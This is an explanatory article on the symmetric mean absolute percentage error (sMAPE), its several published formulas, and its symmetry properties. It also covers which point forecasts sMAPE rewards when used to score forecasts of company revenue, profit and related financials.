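# Symmetric mean absolute percentage error and the M-competitions as benchmarks for point forecasts of company financials

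## What does it take to score a forecast of a company's accounts?

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) measures how far forecasts fell from what happened. It turns each miss into a percentage, so that misses on large and small quantities can be averaged together. Forecasting researchers know it mainly from the M-competitions, six contests that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues began in 1982 to find out which forecasting methods work best. Finance researchers have since used it to score forecasts of company revenue and profit, including those AI systems write. Whether it suits this use depends on what company forecasts look like and what can go wrong in scoring them.

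### What an analyst forecasts

Banks and research firms employ analysts to write reports on publicly traded companies. A typical report describes the company, its industry and the risks, and recommends buying, holding or selling the shares. It also includes a table of forecasts for the next one to three fiscal years, the twelve-month periods covered by a company's annual accounts.

Most lines of that table come from the income statement, which begins with sales and subtracts costs step by step. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, compares it to a set of stairs in its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007). Six items matter here:

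- Revenue is the value of the products and services the company sold.
- Operating income is what remains of revenue after the cost of those products and running expenses such as salaries, research and marketing, but before interest and income tax.
- Net income is what remains after interest and tax as well. If it is negative, the company made a loss.
- Earnings per share (EPS) is net income divided by the number of shares.
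- EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. It is net income with those four items added back; depreciation and amortization are the yearly charges by which a company spreads the cost of long-lived assets over the time it uses them.
- Free cash flow is the cash that the company's operations brought in, less what it spent on things like buildings and equipment.

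Another SEC explainer, *What is an income statement?*, works through a small business with revenue of $835,000, operating profit of $375,000 and net income of $291,000. The table below starts from those three figures. Everything else in it is invented for illustration, including the 100,000 shares and the $40,000 of depreciation and amortization used for the first column.

| Thousands of dollars, except EPS | Last reported year | Forecast, year 1 | Forecast, year 2 | Forecast, year 3 |
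|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 835 | 900 | 970 | 1,040 |
| EBITDA | 415 | 450 | 485 | 520 |
| Operating income | 375 | 405 | 437 | 468 |
| Net income | 291 | 314 | 340 | 364 |
| EPS | $2.91 | $3.14 | $3.40 | $3.64 |
| Free cash flow | 200 | 220 | 240 | 260 |

Some of these labels can refer to more than one figure. SEC staff guidance on *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), meaning figures that fall outside standard American accounting rules, warns that free cash flow has no uniform definition. It also tells companies that calculate EBITDA in their own way to call the result something else, such as "Adjusted EBITDA". EPS has two versions. Basic EPS counts existing shares, while diluted EPS also counts those that would exist if holders of other securities converted them into shares. With 5,000 such extra shares, the company in the table would have a diluted EPS of $2.77 instead of $2.91.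 An analyst who correctly forecast the diluted figure would seem to be about 5% off if the scorer looked up the basic one. The scorer therefore has to check that the forecast and the reported number describe the same thing before applying any formula.

### Forecasts, actuals and two yardsticks

Each number in the three right-hand columns is a point forecast, a single value with no range or probabilities around it. The forecaster may well have a spread of possible outcomes in mind. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, describe a point forecast as one statistic of that spread, such as its mean or median. The actual is the value the company later reports.

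A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it reaches, so the 900 in the table has a horizon of one fiscal year and the 1,040 a horizon of three. These labels are rough, because an analyst who writes late in the fiscal year has usually seen two or three quarterly reports and has much less left to guess than one who writes at its start, though both forecasts are called "one year ahead".

An error means little without something to compare it with, and for company accounts there are two usual benchmarks. One is the consensus, the mean or median of analysts' published forecasts for one company and period. If five analysts expect revenue of 890, 895, 900, 905 and 960, the median is 900 and the mean is 910, so a study that compares a forecaster with the consensus should say which it used.

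The other candidate, the no-change forecast, needs no analysts because it repeats the last known value. For the company in the table, it is revenue of 835 in all three years. If the analyst's figures came true, the no-change forecast would be too low by 65, then 135, then 205, because revenue keeps growing. On other data it is hard to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that it is the best forecast in theory when each value equals the one before plus a random step that averages zero (a random walk), and that any method that seems to do better on such data does so by chance.

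### Why raw errors measure only the largest companies

A forecast of one item at one company is easy to score by the absolute difference between the forecast and the actual figure. Scoring is harder when a test covers many companies.

When companies differ greatly in size, the average raw error can depend almost entirely on the forecast for the largest. Suppose a forecaster overshoots the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales by 50%, or $50 million, and that of a company with $100 billion in sales by 1%, or $1 billion. The average raw error is $525 million. A perfect forecast for the small company would lower it only to $500 million, and so would reducing the error for the large company from 1% to 0.95%.

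The root mean squared error (RMSE), a common measure in statistics, makes this worse because it squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. In the example, the RMSE is about $708 million with the bad forecast of the small company and $707 million with a perfect one.

This has misled forecasting researchers. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, recount how Zellner argued in 1986 that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate in the first M-competition because it had the lowest RMSE. Two years later, Chatfield reexamined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series had largely determined the RMSE rankings.

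The raw error of an earnings-per-share (EPS) forecast also depends on how many shares the company has issued. A two-for-one stock split halves both EPS and the raw error of any EPS forecast without changing the business.

### The percentage error and its two faults

The obvious remedy is to divide each error by the actual. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) does this and averages the results:

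MAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |forecast − actual| / |actual|

Here n is the number of forecasts, Σ means the sum over all of them, and the vertical bars mean ignoring the sign. For the two companies above, the errors are 50% and 1%, so the MAPE is 25.5%. A perfect forecast of the small company would lower it to 0.5%. Both companies now count equally. An investor with most of her money in the large one might not want equal weighting, but a comparison of forecasters across many companies needs it.

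Armstrong and Collopy tested how much the change of measure helps. They drew five small samples of annual series and five of quarterly series from the first M-competition, ranked the same forecasting methods on each sample, and measured how closely the rankings agreed across samples. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the agreement averaged 0.50 for MAPE and 0.20 for RMSE. For forecasts one year ahead, they estimated that a ranking by RMSE would need 170 series to be as dependable as a ranking by MAPE on 49. RMSE rankings agreed more closely for annual series six years ahead (0.54, against 0.30 for MAPE), but on the whole dividing each error by the actual value made rankings much more consistent.

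MAPE is undefined when the actual value is zero, so a company that exactly breaks even has no MAPE for its net income. Actual values close to zero are nearly as bad. If the forecast is an EPS of $0.10 and the actual is $0.01, the error is 900%. In a group of 100 companies where the other 99 forecasts are each 5% off, that one error raises the group's MAPE from 5% to about 14%. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) point out in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that the measures used in the first and third M-competitions can be infinite or undefined in common situations.

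The other problem is that the penalty is lopsided. If the actual is 100, a forecast of zero is 100% too low, and a forecast that can't be negative can't do worse than that on the low side. There is no limit on the high side, where a forecast of 300 is 200% off and a forecast of 1,000 is 900% off. Even specialists have got this the wrong way round. In *Errors on percentage errors*, Hyndman admits that the 2006 paper described the heavier penalty as falling on "positive errors", which under that paper's convention of actual minus forecast are forecasts that were too low.

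MAPE's lopsided penalty gives forecasters a reason to aim low. Say a young company's revenue next year is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 240. The median is 100 and the mean is 130, and either would be a sensible forecast. But the expected percentage error is 53% for a forecast of 100 and 79% for a forecast of 130. It is lowest, at 43%, for a forecast of 50, which is the worst case.

### Why it matters now, and what a good score should do

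Forecasters already know all this. In the third-quarter 2025 issue of *Foresight*, a journal for forecasting practitioners, the editor Mike Gilliland noted that J. Scott Armstrong had described MAPE's asymmetry forty years earlier, and that others had since introduced several versions of a "symmetric" MAPE to correct it. In a special feature in the same issue, three specialists revisited the subject.

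sMAPE is now also used to score forecasts of company accounts. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compares company reports by AI systems with reports by professional analysts. It scores both sets of forecasts with sMAPE, for all six items in the table above and one to three years ahead. For the measure, it cites the published results of M3, the third of Makridakis's forecasting competitions. M3 ranked forecasting methods, but that does not mean its measure can show who is better at forecasting company accounts. A score for that purpose has to meet four requirements.

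The score has to be comparable across companies of different sizes, which rules out raw errors. Percentage measures were designed to meet this requirement.

It should also give forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really think. To ensure this, the people who run the test have to decide what they are asking for. As Hewamalage and colleagues explain, a forecaster minimises the average absolute error by giving the median of the possible outcomes, and the average squared error by giving the mean. For the young company above, the median is 100 and the mean is 130. Either is defensible if the forecasters know in advance which one the test calls for, but a score that is best on average for a forecast of 50 is much harder to defend.

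Losses are another problem, because a percentage of a negative number has no clear meaning. Revenue is almost always positive, but each of the other five items can be zero or negative. Excluding companies that lost money to avoid this problem would remove many of the hardest cases, and a forecaster who failed to predict a loss would not be penalized.

Finally, the score should show whether the forecaster beat a trivial rule. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, treats comparison with reasonable alternatives as the basis of any evaluation, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that a MAPE of 1% is not enough on its own to tell whether a forecast was good. If a company's revenue barely moves from year to year, a no-change forecast may have an even lower error. Armstrong and Collopy proposed dividing the forecaster's error by that of the no-change forecast. In their example, the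 forecast is 120, the last known value is 105 and the actual value is 115. The forecaster is off by 5 and the no-change forecast by 10, so the ratio is 0.5. This ratio can also break down, because if the actual value equals the last known value, the no-change forecast has no error and the division is by zero.

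## What does sMAPE compute, and is it symmetric?

sMAPE differs from MAPE only in what it divides each error by, which is the average size of the forecast and the actual:

sMAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |forecast − actual| / ((|forecast| + |actual|) / 2)

The small company in the earlier example had $100 million in sales and a forecast of $150 million. The error is $50 million, the average of forecast and actual sales is $125 million, and dividing the first by the second gives 40%. For the large company, with a forecast of $101 billion and actual sales of $100 billion, the result is almost exactly 1%. The sMAPE for the pair is the average of these two percentages, 20.5%, compared with a MAPE of 25.5%.

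The next table scores six forecasts against an actual of 100.

| Forecast | Error | Average of forecast and actual | sMAPE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 200% | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 66.7% | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 150 | 50 | 125 | 40% | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 150 | 66.7% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 550 | 163.6% | 900% |

A forecast of zero gets the highest possible score, 200%, and forecasts that are far too high approach 200% without reaching it. This cap limits how much one bad ratio can raise an average. The EPS forecast of $0.10 against an actual of $0.01, which raised a group's MAPE from 5% to about 14%, has an sMAPE of 163.6% and would raise the group's average sMAPE only to about 6.6%.

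The table doesn't settle whether sMAPE is symmetric. Forecasts of 50 and 200 get the same score, though the first misses by 50 and the second by 100. Forecasts of 50 and 150 both miss by 50, but score 66.7% and 40%. Forecasters have meant at least three different things by "symmetric" and have used several formulas under the name sMAPE.

### One name, several formulas

Armstrong published the earliest version in 1985 as the "adjusted MAPE", according to Hyndman's *Errors on percentage errors*. Armstrong wanted to remove MAPE's bias towards low forecasts. His formula was the one above without the absolute value bars in the denominator, so it divided the error by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

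A year later, Flores (1986), in *A pragmatic view of accuracy measurement in forecasting*, gave a version that is exactly half of Armstrong's because it divides by the whole sum rather than half of it. Flores also noted that relative measures can cause trouble when the data contain zeros or numbers close to zero. Practitioners run into this more often than theorists do, since artificially generated series don't usually have zeros.

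In 1993, Makridakis proposed almost the same measure as Armstrong, without crediting him, and called it "symmetric MAPE". This version takes the absolute value of the sum of forecast and actual. Armstrong seems to have lost interest in the measure, since his 1992 comparison of error measures with Collopy doesn't mention it. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from INSEAD business school, recommends symmetric MAPE, along with mean squared error, for reporting the results of a single forecasting method. To compare a method with a benchmark, it instead recommends the difference between their ordinary MAPEs.

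When Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published the M3 results in 2000, they printed the formula without absolute value bars in the denominator, which returned it to Armstrong's version. The formula at the top of this section, which takes the absolute values of the forecast and the actual separately, appeared in a 2004 working paper by Chen and Yang.

The absolute value bars in the denominator make no difference when neither the actual nor the forecast is negative. The next table uses an actual of 100 and includes some negative forecasts.

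| Version | Denominator | Forecast 150 | Forecast −200 | Forecast −400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 1985 | (actual + forecast) / 2 | 40% | −600% | −333% |
| Flores, 1986 | actual + forecast | 20% | −300% | −167% |
| Makridakis, 1993 | \|actual + forecast\| / 2 | 40% | 600% | 333% |
| Makridakis and Hibon, 2000 (M3) | (actual + forecast) / 2 | 40% | −600% | −333% |
| Chen and Yang, 2004 | (\|actual\| + \|forecast\|) / 2 | 40% | 200% | 200% |

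A negative score makes no sense for an "absolute percentage error", as Hyndman and Koehler remarked in 2006, and it can distort an average. Suppose 99 forecasts each score 10%, and the hundredth forecast is −200 when the actual value is 100. Under Armstrong's formula the average drops to 3.9%, so the bad forecast improves the result. The average is 15.9% under the 1993 formula and 11.9% under today's.

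Hyndman found that the people who proposed these formulas also misstated their ranges. Armstrong gave 0 to 200, Flores gave an upper bound of 100, and the M3 paper gave −200 to 200. Armstrong's and Flores's limits hold only if no forecast or actual is negative. With a forecast of −99 and an actual of 100, the two sum to 1 and Armstrong's formula gives 39,800%. With a forecast of −101, the sum is −1 and the score is −40,200%. As the forecast approaches −100, the score grows without limit, positive from above −100 and negative from below. The 1993 version can't go below zero, but it has no upper limit. Hyndman credits Chen and Yang with giving the correct range for their formula (0 to 2, because they don't multiply by 100) and suggests that Armstrong and Makridakis may have intended that formula.

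The versions of sMAPE give different results on M3 because some submitted forecasts were negative, though all the data were positive. Hyndman couldn't reproduce the published scores with any definition of sMAPE.

### Why two published scores can differ by a factor of two

Negative forecasts are rare in most revenue tests. Flores's halving causes confusion more often, because it changes every score and both scales are still in use. NeuroBench's *sMAPE* documentation, part of a benchmark for brain-inspired computing, describes a score from 0 to 200. *Spatio-temporal visualization and forecasting of PM10*, a study of air pollution in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, divides by the whole sum, so its scores can't exceed 100%. *Using meta-learning to recommend an appropriate time-series forecasting model* also divides by the whole sum, but takes the absolute value of the sum, as Makridakis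 did in 1993. That combination isn't in the table above.

Software adds to the confusion. The *SMAPE* documentation page for permetrics, a Python library of accuracy measures, lists four versions, with maximum scores of 200%, 2, 100% and 1. A forecast of double the actual value scores 66.7%, 0.667, 33.3% and 0.333 respectively. The page credits the halved version to Makridakis in 1993, whereas Hyndman's history credits it to Flores.

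So a published sMAPE of 10% may describe forecasts that are typically about 10% off or about 20% off. If the paper prints its formula, the denominator shows which. If it omits the formula but reports MAPE, and the errors are small, an sMAPE close to the MAPE suggests the 0 to 200% scale, and one about half the MAPE suggests the halved version. All scores below use the 0 to 200% scale.

### What happens if forecast and actual trade places

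Makridakis argued for sMAPE with two examples. If the actual is 150 and the forecast is 100, the absolute percentage error is 50/150, or 33%. If the actual is 100 and the forecast is 150, it is 50/100, or 50%. MAPE therefore depends on which number was the forecast. sMAPE is 40% in both cases because swapping the numbers changes neither their difference nor their average.

That is a symmetry, and today's formula has it for any pair of numbers, but it is less clear why a scorer should want it. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error for time series forecasting*, point out that the two examples have different actuals. (This Chen is not the Chen of the 2004 working paper.) Armstrong's complaint concerned forecasts of the same actual and was strongest for extreme forecasts. On their reading, Armstrong wanted the worst possible low forecast,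 zero, to score the same as the worst possible high forecast, an infinitely large one. sMAPE does achieve that, because the two extremes share the limit of 200%, but this doesn't follow from the fact that swapping the forecast and the actual leaves the score unchanged.

In *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen give an argument for treating forecast and actual as interchangeable. They ask why one should divide by the average of the two and not, say, by the larger one. They start from the idea that a measurement is also only an approximation, so the forecast and the measured value both estimate some unknown true value v. The natural score is then the smallest relative error e for which both lie within e of the same v.

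With the numbers 100 and 150, it works like this. If 100 is at most e below v, then v can't be more than 100 / (1 − e). If 150 is at most e above v, then v can't be less than 150 / (1 + e). Some v satisfies both conditions only if

150 / (1 + e) ≤ 100 / (1 − e)

which simplifies to 50 ≤ 250 × e, so the smallest possible e is 20%. The true value would then be 125, with one number 20% below it and the other 20% above. For any two positive numbers the same steps give the difference divided by the sum, which is the halved sMAPE.

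The argument fits physical measurements, such as temperature readings, better than company financials. An analyst who forecasts next year's revenue is trying to predict the figure the company will report, and the scorer doesn't normally treat that figure as another estimate of an unknown truth. The forecast and the actual play different roles, so a score isn't more correct just because it treats them interchangeably.

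### Equal misses above and below the actual

sMAPE does not give the same score to a forecast 10 too high and a forecast 10 too low, which is probably what most people expect "symmetric" to mean. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) made this objection in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* six years after Makridakis's proposal.

For a given actual, MAPE treats errors of the same size above and below it equally, but sMAPE does not. If the actual is 100, forecasts of 110 and 90 both have an absolute percentage error of 10%. Under sMAPE, the forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and the forecast of 90 scores 10.5%. Goodwin and Lawton were disputing the reason people gave for replacing MAPE, which was that it treats the two kinds of error differently. They concluded that the modified measure is "far from symmetric", particularly when the errors are large.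 Anne Koehler made the same point in a 2001 commentary on M3, apparently without knowing of their paper.

The asymmetry arises because the forecast is part of the denominator. Raising the forecast by 10 also raises the average by 5, which softens the score, while lowering it by 10 shrinks the average. If d is the miss as a share of the actual, a high forecast scores d / (1 + d/2) and a low one d / (1 − d/2). The gap grows quickly:

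| Miss, with an actual of 100 | sMAPE if too high | sMAPE if too low |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| 50 | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 62.1% | 163.6% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 200% |

A low forecast has a higher sMAPE than an equally wrong high one, by a percentage roughly equal to the size of the miss. The low forecast's sMAPE is about 10% higher when both are 10% off, and a little over 20% higher when both are 20% off, but three times as high when both are 100% off.

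A larger miss can get a better (lower) sMAPE even when every number is positive. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 190 misses by 90 and scores 62.1%, while a forecast of 50 misses by 50 and scores 66.7%.

Goodwin and Lawton also showed that sMAPE can sometimes fall as the absolute error grows. The 1993 formula does this with negative forecasts. If the actual is 100 and the forecast is −200, the error is 300 and the denominator, half the absolute value of their sum, is 50, so the score is 600%. A forecast of −400 has a larger error of 500, but the denominator is 150, so the score is only 333%. A forecast of −1,000 scores 244%. As the forecast falls further below −100, the denominator grows proportionally faster than the error, and the score approaches 200%.

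With absolute value bars around each number separately, all three of these forecasts score 200%. A worse forecast no longer gets a better score, but the measure still doesn't distinguish a bad forecast from a much worse one, which is a serious problem for companies that make losses.

### Equal ratios

Forecasts of 50 and 200 have the same sMAPE in the first table because one is half the actual value and the other is double it. When the forecast and the actual value are both positive, sMAPE depends only on the ratio of the larger to the smaller, so it doesn't matter which is larger.

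To see this, write r for the forecast divided by the actual. Dividing the top and bottom of a single sMAPE term by the actual gives

2 × |r − 1| / (r + 1)

Dividing top and bottom again, this time by the square root of r, gives

2 × |√r − 1/√r| / (√r + 1/√r)

Replacing r by 1/r and simplifying only swaps the two terms in the numerator and in the denominator, so the score stays the same. A forecast of three times the actual value therefore scores the same as a forecast of a third of it (100%), and ten times scores the same as a tenth (163.6%).

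The last expression is also a well-known function in disguise. Let L be the log ratio, the natural logarithm of r. It is zero for a perfect forecast, 0.693 for a forecast of double the actual and −0.693 for a forecast of half. Since √r equals e^(L/2), each term of sMAPE is

2 × |e^(L/2) − e^(−L/2)| / (e^(L/2) + e^(−L/2)) = 2 × tanh(|L| / 2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. For doubling or halving, tanh(0.347) is one third, and twice that is 0.667, or 66.7%.

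Near zero, the expression is close to |L| − |L|³/12, so for small errors sMAPE is practically the size of the log ratio. For large ones it falls behind:

| Larger number divided by smaller | Size of log ratio × 100 | sMAPE | MAPE if forecast too high | MAPE if forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.9 | 4.9% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 1.25 | 22.3 | 22.2% | 25% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 40.5 | 40.0% | 50% | 33.3% |
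| 2 | 69.3 | 66.7% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 109.9 | 100% | 200% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 230.3 | 163.6% | 900% | 90% |
| 100 | 460.5 | 196.0% | 9,900% | 99% |

sMAPE is nearly equal to the log ratio when the forecast and the actual value differ by a factor of up to about 1.5. It is only about 4% smaller than the log ratio at a factor of 2, but 29% smaller at a factor of 10. A forecast that is off by a factor of 100 scores only 32 points higher than one that is off by a factor of 10.

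Whether this levelling off is useful depends on where the extreme errors come from. Suppose someone scoring 100 revenue forecasts reads one in the wrong unit, making it 1,000 times too high. This adds about 2 points to the group's sMAPE and about 1,000 points to its MAPE. If the forecast is 1,000 times too low instead, MAPE rises by only 1 point. Chen and colleagues count sMAPE's resistance to outliers among its advantages. That resistance also makes unit errors easy to overlook, since an average of 9% instead of 7% doesn't look suspicious.

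If the extreme errors are real, the flat part of the curve changes what counts as a good forecast. If the two possible values are 50 and 200, a forecast of 50 scores 0% against one and 120% against the other, for a total of 120%. A forecast of 100 scores 66.7% against each, for a total of 133.3%. Kreinovich and colleagues say that the geometric mean of the two values (the square root of their product), which is 100 here, gives the lowest total. They look for the point where the slope of the total is zero, but in this case that point is a local maximum.

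### The same fraction in economics

Economists who study individual firms have long used the fraction inside sMAPE to measure growth. They divide the change in a firm's employment or sales by the average of the old and new values, which gives the midpoint growth rate. The absolute value of this rate is an sMAPE term with last year's value in place of the forecast.

Their reasons for using the midpoint growth rate also apply here. A firm that goes from 100 workers to 150 and back to 100 has ordinary growth rates of +50% and −33%, so it appears to have grown overall. Its midpoint growth rates are +40% and −40%. A firm that opens during the year has no ordinary growth rate because it started from zero, but its midpoint growth rate is +200%. A firm that closes has a midpoint growth rate of −200%.

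The no-change forecast predicts last year's value, so its sMAPE is the average absolute midpoint growth rate of the companies. The company in section 1 had revenue of 835 and a forecast of 900. If the 900 proves right, the no-change forecast will have an sMAPE of 65 / 867.5, or 7.5%, which is also the company's midpoint growth rate. A table of past midpoint growth rates therefore gives the score that any forecaster of the same companies and years has to beat.

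Treating zero this way makes sense for a firm that closes, since it has shrunk as far as it can, but it is less convenient for forecasting. When the actual is zero, every nonzero forecast gets 200%, however close it was. *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (Kolassa, 2026) lists this among the measure's shortcomings, giving the score as 2 because it doesn't use percentages.

### Does sMAPE favour high forecasts?

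Sources disagree about whether sMAPE penalises high or low forecasts more heavily, and each view is true of some comparisons and false of others. Many say it favours high forecasts. Chen and colleagues, for instance, say that it penalises under-estimates more than over-estimates. The permetrics documentation warns that every version of sMAPE penalises over-forecasting more heavily.

If one forecast is too high and another is too low by the same amount for the same actual value, sMAPE gives the high forecast the better score, as Goodwin and Lawton showed. With an actual of 100, a forecast of 120 scores 18.2% and a forecast of 80 scores 22.2%. Forecasters in a contest predict the same actuals, so the complaint that sMAPE is asymmetric is justified there.

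If the forecast is fixed at 100 instead, an actual of 80 (a forecast 20 too high) gives 22.2%, and an actual of 120 (a forecast 20 too low) gives 18.2%. Over-forecasting is now penalized more, as the permetrics page states. This reverses the result for a fixed actual, because swapping the forecast and the actual doesn't change the score. For a gap of 20, the pair with the larger numbers always scores better.

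Neither statement is true if one measures misses as ratios. With an actual of 100, a forecast of 120 is 1.2 times the actual, so the matching low forecast is 100 divided by 1.2, or 83.3, rather than 80. sMAPE is 18.2% for both forecasts, while MAPE is 20% for the high one and 16.7% for the low one. By this standard, sMAPE is symmetric and MAPE favours low forecasts.

Hyndman finds the debate not particularly useful, because whether symmetry matters, and on what scale, depends entirely on the problem. For many one-year forecasts of company revenue, the errors are small enough that the choice of scale hardly matters. Forecasts 5% above and 5% below actual revenue get sMAPE scores about a quarter of a point apart. Because costs take up most of revenue, the same dollar miss is a larger percentage of profit. Suppose the company from section 1 forecasts revenue of 900 and net income of 314, and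 revenue then comes in at 855 with costs unchanged. Ignoring tax, net income is 269. The revenue forecast was 5.3% too high and the net income forecast 16.7% too high. Forecasts 16.7% above and below actual net income would get sMAPE scores nearly 3 points apart.

Longer horizons have a similar effect, because errors in growth compound. Suppose a company with revenue of 100 grows 10% a year for three years and reaches 133.1. One analyst expected 20% annual growth and forecast 172.8, and another expected no growth and forecast 100. Both were wrong about annual growth by 10 percentage points. The pessimist has the lower MAPE (24.9% versus 29.8%), but the optimist has the lower sMAPE (26.0% versus 28.4%).

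## Which forecast does sMAPE reward?

The pessimist and the optimist each had to pick one number from a range of possible outcomes before the company reported 133.1. The best number to pick depends on how the scorer measures error. The optimal forecast under a measure is the number with the lowest expected score, given what the forecaster believes. All amounts below are zero or positive, as revenue is, because losses cause further problems.

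### Each measure has its own best answer

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a very volatile asset value and had three imaginary forecasters predict it one day ahead. The statistician knows how the simulation works and forecasts the true mean for each day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. These are their average scores on four measures, with percentage errors as fractions (1.00 means 100%):

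| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by actual | Error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician knows far more than the other two forecasters but beats them only on squared error. Mr. Bayes has the same knowledge as the statistician and also knows which error measure the scorer will use. He forecasts the mean for squared error, 0.455 times the mean for absolute error, and 2.366 times the mean for absolute error divided by the forecast. For absolute error divided by the actual value, as in MAPE, he forecasts 0.0000000001, because some of the simulated values are tiny and a forecast near zero can never be more than 100% off.

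The rules behind these choices hold for any beliefs about the outcome. As section 1 explained, the best forecast is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. For MAPE it is a weighted median, with each outcome's probability weighted by 1 divided by the outcome. For the young company whose revenue is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 240, the weights are 0.02, 0.01 and about 0.004. The outcome of 50 carries 59% of the total and is therefore the weighted median, which is why the worst case was the best forecast under MAPE.

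Yanchenko, Deng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* that this weighted median is never above the ordinary one and is sometimes much lower. Tofallis reports in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy* that choosing between methods by MAPE also systematically favors those whose predictions are too low.

Gneiting calls a score consistent for a target, such as the median, if forecasters who state that target always get the lowest expected score, whatever their beliefs. Absolute error is consistent for the median and squared error for the mean. MAPE is consistent only for a particular weighted median, which people rarely ask for.

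### The balance condition for sMAPE

sMAPE is not among the measures Gneiting analysed. As late as 2019, R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) called what it rewards "a complete mystery" and gave this as a reason not to use it. One can work out the answer with a little calculus.

Suppose the forecast is x and the actual turns out to be y. Raising x slightly makes the score worse if y is below x and better if y is above x. In both cases the score changes at the same rate:

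4y / (x + y)²

At the optimal forecast, the expected harm from raising x has to equal the expected benefit. If Y stands for the uncertain outcome, and its possible values form a continuous range, this means

E[Y / (x + Y)², over outcomes below x] = E[Y / (x + Y)², over outcomes above x]

where E is the expected value, and each side counts the outcomes on the other side of x as zero.

For an ordinary median, the two sides would contain equal probability. Here each outcome also has a weight that depends on its ratio to the forecast. Multiplying both sides by 4x makes the weight 1 for an outcome equal to the forecast, 0.89 for double or half the forecast, 0.64 for four times or a quarter, 0.33 for ten times or a tenth, and 0.04 for a hundred times or a hundredth. So the optimal forecast under sMAPE is a kind of median that largely ignores outcomes far from it.

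The weights are the same for outcomes of double and half the forecast, so they cancel out if the forecaster's beliefs are symmetric in logarithms, meaning that double the median is as likely as half of it, and likewise for any other multiple. The median then satisfies the condition, and it is also the best forecast if the beliefs have a single peak. In the simplest such belief, the log of the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere within a distance h of its centre. With a forecast at the centre, the log ratio of forecast to actual runs from −h to h. Raising the log of the forecast by d changes this range to −h + d to h + d, which replaces some log ratios of size h or less with ones larger than h. Since sMAPE depends only on the size of the log ratio and rises with it, the expected score gets worse. Any symmetric, single-peaked belief is a mixture of such flat ones with the same centre,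 so the median is optimal for all of them.

Beliefs that are only roughly symmetric often lead to the same answer. For the young company, the expected sMAPE is 65.9% for a forecast of 50, 49.7% for 100, 58.1% for the mean of 130, and 71.1% for 240. The median of 100 has the lowest expected sMAPE, and most people would find it more sensible than 50, the forecast that minimises expected MAPE.

### A lognormal example

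Forecasters often describe uncertain revenue with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve. If an analyst's distribution has a median of 100 and a log standard deviation (the width of that bell curve) of 0.5, the analyst sees about a two-thirds chance that revenue will fall between 61 and 165.

For a lognormal distribution with median 100 and log standard deviation 0.5, the mean is 100 × e^0.125, or about 113, because the distribution has a long upper tail. The optimal forecast under MAPE is 100 × e^−0.25, or about 78, which is also the most likely value. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual gives an optimal forecast of 100 × e^0.25, or about 128. sMAPE divides by the average of the two, and its optimal forecast is the median, 100.

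| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 70.0 | 47.5 | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| 100 | 61.8 | 43.4 | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| 113 | 60.4 | 44.7 | 50.3% | 39.4% |

Three analysts with identical beliefs could submit these three numbers, and each would have the lowest expected error under a different measure. The expected error of the 78 forecast is about 5 points lower than that of the 100 forecast under MAPE, but about 4 points higher under sMAPE.

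This is a wide distribution for an established company one year ahead. With a log standard deviation of 0.1, about two-thirds of outcomes lie between 90 and 111. The optimal forecasts are then 99.0 under MAPE, 100 under sMAPE and 100.5 under squared error, a difference hardly any analyst would notice.

### Where the measure penalises a hedge

sMAPE's good behaviour depends on beliefs having a single peak. Consider a pharmaceutical company waiting for regulators to decide on a new drug. It will have revenue of $50 million next year if they reject the drug and $200 million if they approve it, and an analyst thinks the two are equally likely.

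| Forecast ($ million) | sMAPE if rejected | sMAPE if approved | Expected sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 120% | 60% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 125 | 85.7% | 46.2% | 65.9% |
| 200 | 120% | 0% | 60% |

A forecast of 100 satisfies the balance condition, since 50/150² equals 200/300². But the condition also holds at peaks of the expected score, and 100 is the peak from section 2, the worst forecast between 50 and 200. An investor who wants to know what the company is worth would probably ask for the mean, 125, but the analyst gets a lower expected sMAPE by forecasting either 50 or 200.

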